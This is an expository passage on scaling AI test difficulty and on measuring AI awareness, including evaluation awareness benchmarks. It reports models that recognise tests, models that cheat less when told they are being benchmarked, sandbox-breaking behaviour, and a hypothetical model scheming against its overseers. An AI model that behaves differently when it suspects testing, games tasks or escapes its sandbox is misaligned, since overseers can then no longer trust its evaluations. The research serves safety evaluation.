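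Gaps in the reference machine's knowledge also raise an item's measured difficulty. Two of the ten hardest items, at 237 and 242 bits, have descriptions that spell out lists, such as the pigs' building materials in *The Three Little Pigs*. The strongest models usually solve both. Hernández-Orallo reports that a longer search lowered the measured difficulty of both items.

The choice of machine can change an item's difficulty substantially. The item with the months has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two machines needed the complete rule. On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had certified, each machine's answers also correlated more strongly with its own difficulties than with the other's, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. Hernández-Orallo therefore never ranks a reference machine alongside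 the test models.

His main reply to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary is that it hardly affects how the models rank. The rankings from the three machines correlate at 0.92 to 0.99. He also suggests combining the machines by taking the lowest difficulty that any of them finds for an item, which removes gaps specific to one machine. On the 62 items that at least one machine certified, the combined difficulties correlate with success at −0.79, the same as Qwen3-14B's difficulties do on the 51 items it certified. But combining machines does not help with the hardest items, because only Qwen3-14B certified the ten items above 190 bits. The machines' agreement on how to rank current models is therefore no evidence that they would agree on the difficulty of unsolved items.

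A stronger reference machine could certify more of the hardest items, but it might also let in items whose difficulty is rated far too low. Someone could base a sequence on a hash function, the same kind of function that made the password question unanswerable. The rule might take only 40 bits to describe, although its output looks random. A search through all 40-bit descriptions could still find it in about a trillion tries, so Levin's bound would hold. But the sequence would lack the clues that make such a search unnecessary for ordinary 40-bit items.

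The present battery avoids such items because Qwen3-14B cannot calculate a hash function and so cannot certify them, though a stronger machine or one that can run code could. Hernández-Orallo proposes looking for simple rules whose measured complexity hardly falls when the machine is given the sequence. He would inspect these items and perhaps exclude them, but he does not want to remove items simply because nobody can solve them. Doing so would make the test depend on a population of test-takers again, and a sequence that looks random today may turn out to follow from an idea nobody has had yet.

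The requirement that items be unquestionable has a similar weakness. Gemini 3.6 Flash proposes the rival rules, and a much stronger system might find a simpler one that Gemini missed. The test would then mark that system's answer wrong even though it was better than the official one. The nursery rhyme shows that this can happen even on easy items. On the snooker item, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave the same wrong continuation at least once. They may have taken the same shortcut or found a rule that the search overlooked. Hernández-Orallo's later check did not list the item as faulty, but a checker at the present level could not always tell whether an item is faulty when far stronger systems take the test.

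C-test ONE also covers only sequences, with rules in English that draw mostly on Western culture. It tests finding a hidden rule, which is an important part of science, but not choosing which experiment to run, carrying out a long project or dealing with other people. Hernández-Orallo sees it as the start of a series and suggests small games as the next step. For these, he would measure the complexity of a successful strategy rather than of the game itself.

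The claim about unsolved items can be tested later. Stronger systems than those in the experiment already exist, including Claude Fable 5.2. If they and their successors solve new items at 200 bits well before those at 300, Qwen3-14B's values will have predicted an order of difficulty that no test-taker's results could have shown at the time. If they solve them in no particular order, the high values measure little more than the length of the rules. The published items may end up in training data, but the procedure can produce new ones. Building another hundred valid items and calculating their values in bits with all three reference machines would take about 130 hours on one graphics card and roughly $140 in Gemini fees.

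## Can awareness be measured on such a scale?

Researchers have also begun to grade AI systems by how aware they are, and one recent benchmark gives each model an awareness score out of 100. If awareness formed a single scale, current models could anchor it the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the ECI.

Awareness has several meanings in this field. In the broadest sense, a system is aware of something if it can take in information about it and use that information to guide its actions, as a robot does when it steers around a box. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is helping a customer or taking a test. Awareness can also mean consciousness, or felt experience. Behavioural tests could produce a scale only for the first two. A language model has learned from many human descriptions of pain, so it could describe pain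 convincingly whether or not it felt any.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many researchers regard awareness as a prerequisite for it. But meeting a prerequisite is weak evidence of consciousness, because a system could be aware and still lack something else that consciousness requires. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) separates awareness from consciousness, so that artificial systems can be compared without settling whether any of them is conscious.

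### Profiles of awareness

Meertens and colleagues define awareness as a system's abilities to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action. These abilities must be reliable and carry over to new conditions. A thermostat does not qualify, because it responds to temperature but cannot adapt its response or combine the reading with other information.

They set four requirements for any evaluation. It must suit the system's domain, since a delivery robot and a program that reads medical scans need different information. It must work at any scale, because a swarm of drones may have abilities that no single drone has. It must have several dimensions. Finally, it must predict how well a system performs its tasks and describe general abilities, so that one lucky success does not count.

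For robots and similar systems, they suggest five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the system keeps track of | Example of an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Distance, direction and position | Mapping a building while moving through it |
| Temporal | Order, duration and change | Anticipating what happens next |
| Self-awareness | Its own physical state | Noticing a fault |
| Metacognitive | Its own processing | Judging when to seek more information |
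| Agentive | The actions open to it | Coordinating with others |

The list is provisional. A conference summary of the method, *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?*, describes the agentive dimension differently, as information about goals, intentions and the effects of actions.

To compare systems of different kinds, Meertens and colleagues borrow from research on animals. Biologists give crows and apes different versions of a task, each suited to the animal's body, in the hope of testing the same ability. Testers would likewise adapt tasks to each machine, use several tasks per ability, and apply the same measures of success to every system. Each system would get a profile with a separate reading on each dimension. The method is still a plan, since the tasks and measures are not settled and the published profiles of three machines are hypothetical. Meertens and colleagues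 also leave the hardest case, comparing machines with people, unresolved.

Turning a profile into one number would require a zero, a unit and a rule for weighing the dimensions. The zero would have to be the point where flexible use of information begins, and nobody has specified that point. A system whose actions don't depend on any information would be too low a zero, because a thermostat would then score above zero even though it doesn't count as aware.

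The unit is even harder to choose. It could be the amount of information a system uses, or how much that information improves its performance. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with warehouse robots which shows that these two units can rank the same settings differently. The robots knew either which quadrant a box was in or its exact location, and they could either only detect a fault or also diagnose it. The setting with the most information on both dimensions was not the most efficient, so it was the most aware by the first unit but not by the second.

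### Knowledge of oneself

Situational awareness also has several parts, and a model can have some without the others. In 2022, a researcher at OpenAI distinguished three of them. Self-knowledge is what a model knows about itself, such as how its developer trained it, and an ordinary exam can test it. Introspection is a model's direct access to its own states. Self-location means that the model treats facts about itself as being about itself, and acts on them.

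The researcher proposed testing introspection by having two similar models, trained on nearly the same data, predict which questions each of them will answer correctly. Suppose model A is right about its own answers 95% of the time and about model B's 90% of the time, while B is right 90% of the time about either. The training data are unlikely to explain A's advantage, so A probably has some direct access to its own knowledge.

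The researcher also imagined three systems, each of which lacks one of these abilities:

| Imaginary system | Self-knowledge | Introspection | Self-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text predictor that has read many studies of itself | High | High | Very low |
| An assistant trained on short office tasks | High | Very low | High |
| A gaming companion whose training data omit most facts about AI | Low | High | High |

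The text predictor might know that a certain action would serve its goals and still not take it, because it treats this like a fact about any other model and cannot apply it to its own behaviour. An average would put all three systems at about the same level and hide the differences that matter to a developer. A developer worried about a model scheming against its overseers, for example, would have less reason to fear the text predictor.

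The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test such abilities in real models. It covers seven components of situational awareness. In one question, the model must choose which plan it could better carry out to persuade someone, either replying thoughtfully to messages or relying on its charm, wit and beauty. In another task, it must recognise its own writing.

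A human baseline for such questions is awkward because the correct answer depends on who is answering. A charming person could truthfully choose the second plan. Li, Xu and colleagues reused questions of this kind but left them out of their comparison with people for that reason.

### An awareness score out of 100

Their benchmark, AwarenessBench, does produce a single number. It has 14,381 questions on 15 functions, which fall into four dimensions: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. A model's score is the average of its four dimension scores. Li, Xu and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and gave 153 of the questions to 36 people in three equal groups. On the questions for people, the results were:

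| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |
| Weakest model | 42.3 |

The best model's lead over the engineers is smaller than the value of an average question, so it does not show that the model is more aware than they are. The human scores also depend on which questions were suitable for people. The weakest group of people beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, but only two of the four functions in that dimension remained after the unsuitable questions were removed. On one of those two, the human score was fixed at 100% because scores in a pilot test had reached the ceiling.

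A score of 100 would not mean complete awareness either. To test whether a model has a stable image of itself, Li, Xu and colleagues ask it the same question ten times, such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is, and add up the squared shares of its different answers. Five votes for vanilla and five for chocolate give 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%. A program that can only print "vanilla" would get 100%. Another measure compares a model's stated confidence with its success rate. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and always reports 30% confidence would also get 100%, even though it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

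Performance on two functions, maintaining a stable self-image and reporting which information went into an answer, tended to fall as the overall score rose. On a logistic curve, both functions would have a negative slope, so more awareness would predict worse results on them. The equal-weighted average can still rank these models roughly, but it probably does not measure one underlying quantity.

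### Telling a test from real use

The most actively measured form of awareness is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers show a model conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and ask which is which. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

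*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on chat transcripts that Needham and colleagues had collected in 2025. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with a human score of 0.819 from the 2025 study. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 stronger models on 746 newer transcripts. Those models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. To show that models have overtaken people, people would need to judge the newer transcripts too.

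For this one skill, a zero and a unit are available. If a test-taker's ratings of the two kinds of transcript form bell curves of equal width, the distance d between the curves, in standard deviations, is:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives d = 0, Qwen3-14B's score of 0.714 gives d = 0.80, and the human score of 0.819 gives d = 1.29. The scale has no upper limit, but its values depend on the transcripts. If test makers imitate real use more closely, every test-taker's d falls even though their awareness hasn't declined.

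The choice of questions also affects the score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a model's AUROC can be up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for that model. That difference is more than half the gap between their weakest and strongest models. In a separate experiment with six models as judges, all six were least likely to mistake a real conversation for a test when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, so the mix of real transcripts can change the ranking. Even so, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

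More fundamentally, these tests may not measure awareness at all. Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format, such as multiple choice, no longer revealed whether they came from a test. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing. That model had apparently recognised the format of tests more than their purpose. However, in a separate experiment with reworded prompts, a simple classifier could still distinguish tests from real use almost perfectly using the models' internal activity, even where the models' answers had become much worse. An awareness scale would have to specify whether it measures what a model represents internally or what it can express in its answers.

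Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at spotting tests were less easily swayed by how a harmful request was framed (−0.79). Capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlate fairly strongly even across categories. With about 35 models, the study could easily have missed weak correlations, and many of the models were small and performed close to chance. Still, the results show little sign of a general factor that a single scale could measure.

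### Current models as anchors

The latest models appear to be further along this scale. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic also looks for such suspicion in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this suspicion influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

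These percentages rank the four models, but they combine awareness with a tendency to act on it. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that noticed every test and always behaved this way would score 0%.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with the same ambiguity. When a sentence was added to a task prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model may be better at applying the information to itself, or the older one may have understood it equally well and cheated anyway. peralice calls the results very tentative. A model that knows it is being tested may answer differently, which makes its score less reliable as a calibration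 point.

Present models can therefore order the lower part of some awareness scales, at least roughly. Extending such a scale beyond people is harder because there is no agreement on what greater awareness than a human's would consist of. Most people would accept that solving problems nobody else can solve shows greater intelligence, but it is unclear whether a warehouse system that tracks a million parcels at once, far more than any person could, is more aware or just has a larger database. Under the definition by Meertens and colleagues, information matters only if it serves the system's goals, so a system that already uses everything relevant may be unable to become more aware.

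Some narrower skills can be tested above human level. One is telling tests from real use. Researchers know which transcripts came from tests, so they can credit a model for spotting clues that no person notices. But if a test were indistinguishable from real use, even the most aware system could only guess. Introspection may be measurable further above human level. A model could predict what researchers will find when they examine its internal activity, and they could check the prediction. People cannot report the firing of their own neurons, so a model that predicted its internal activity well would surpass them at introspection, though perhaps at nothing else.
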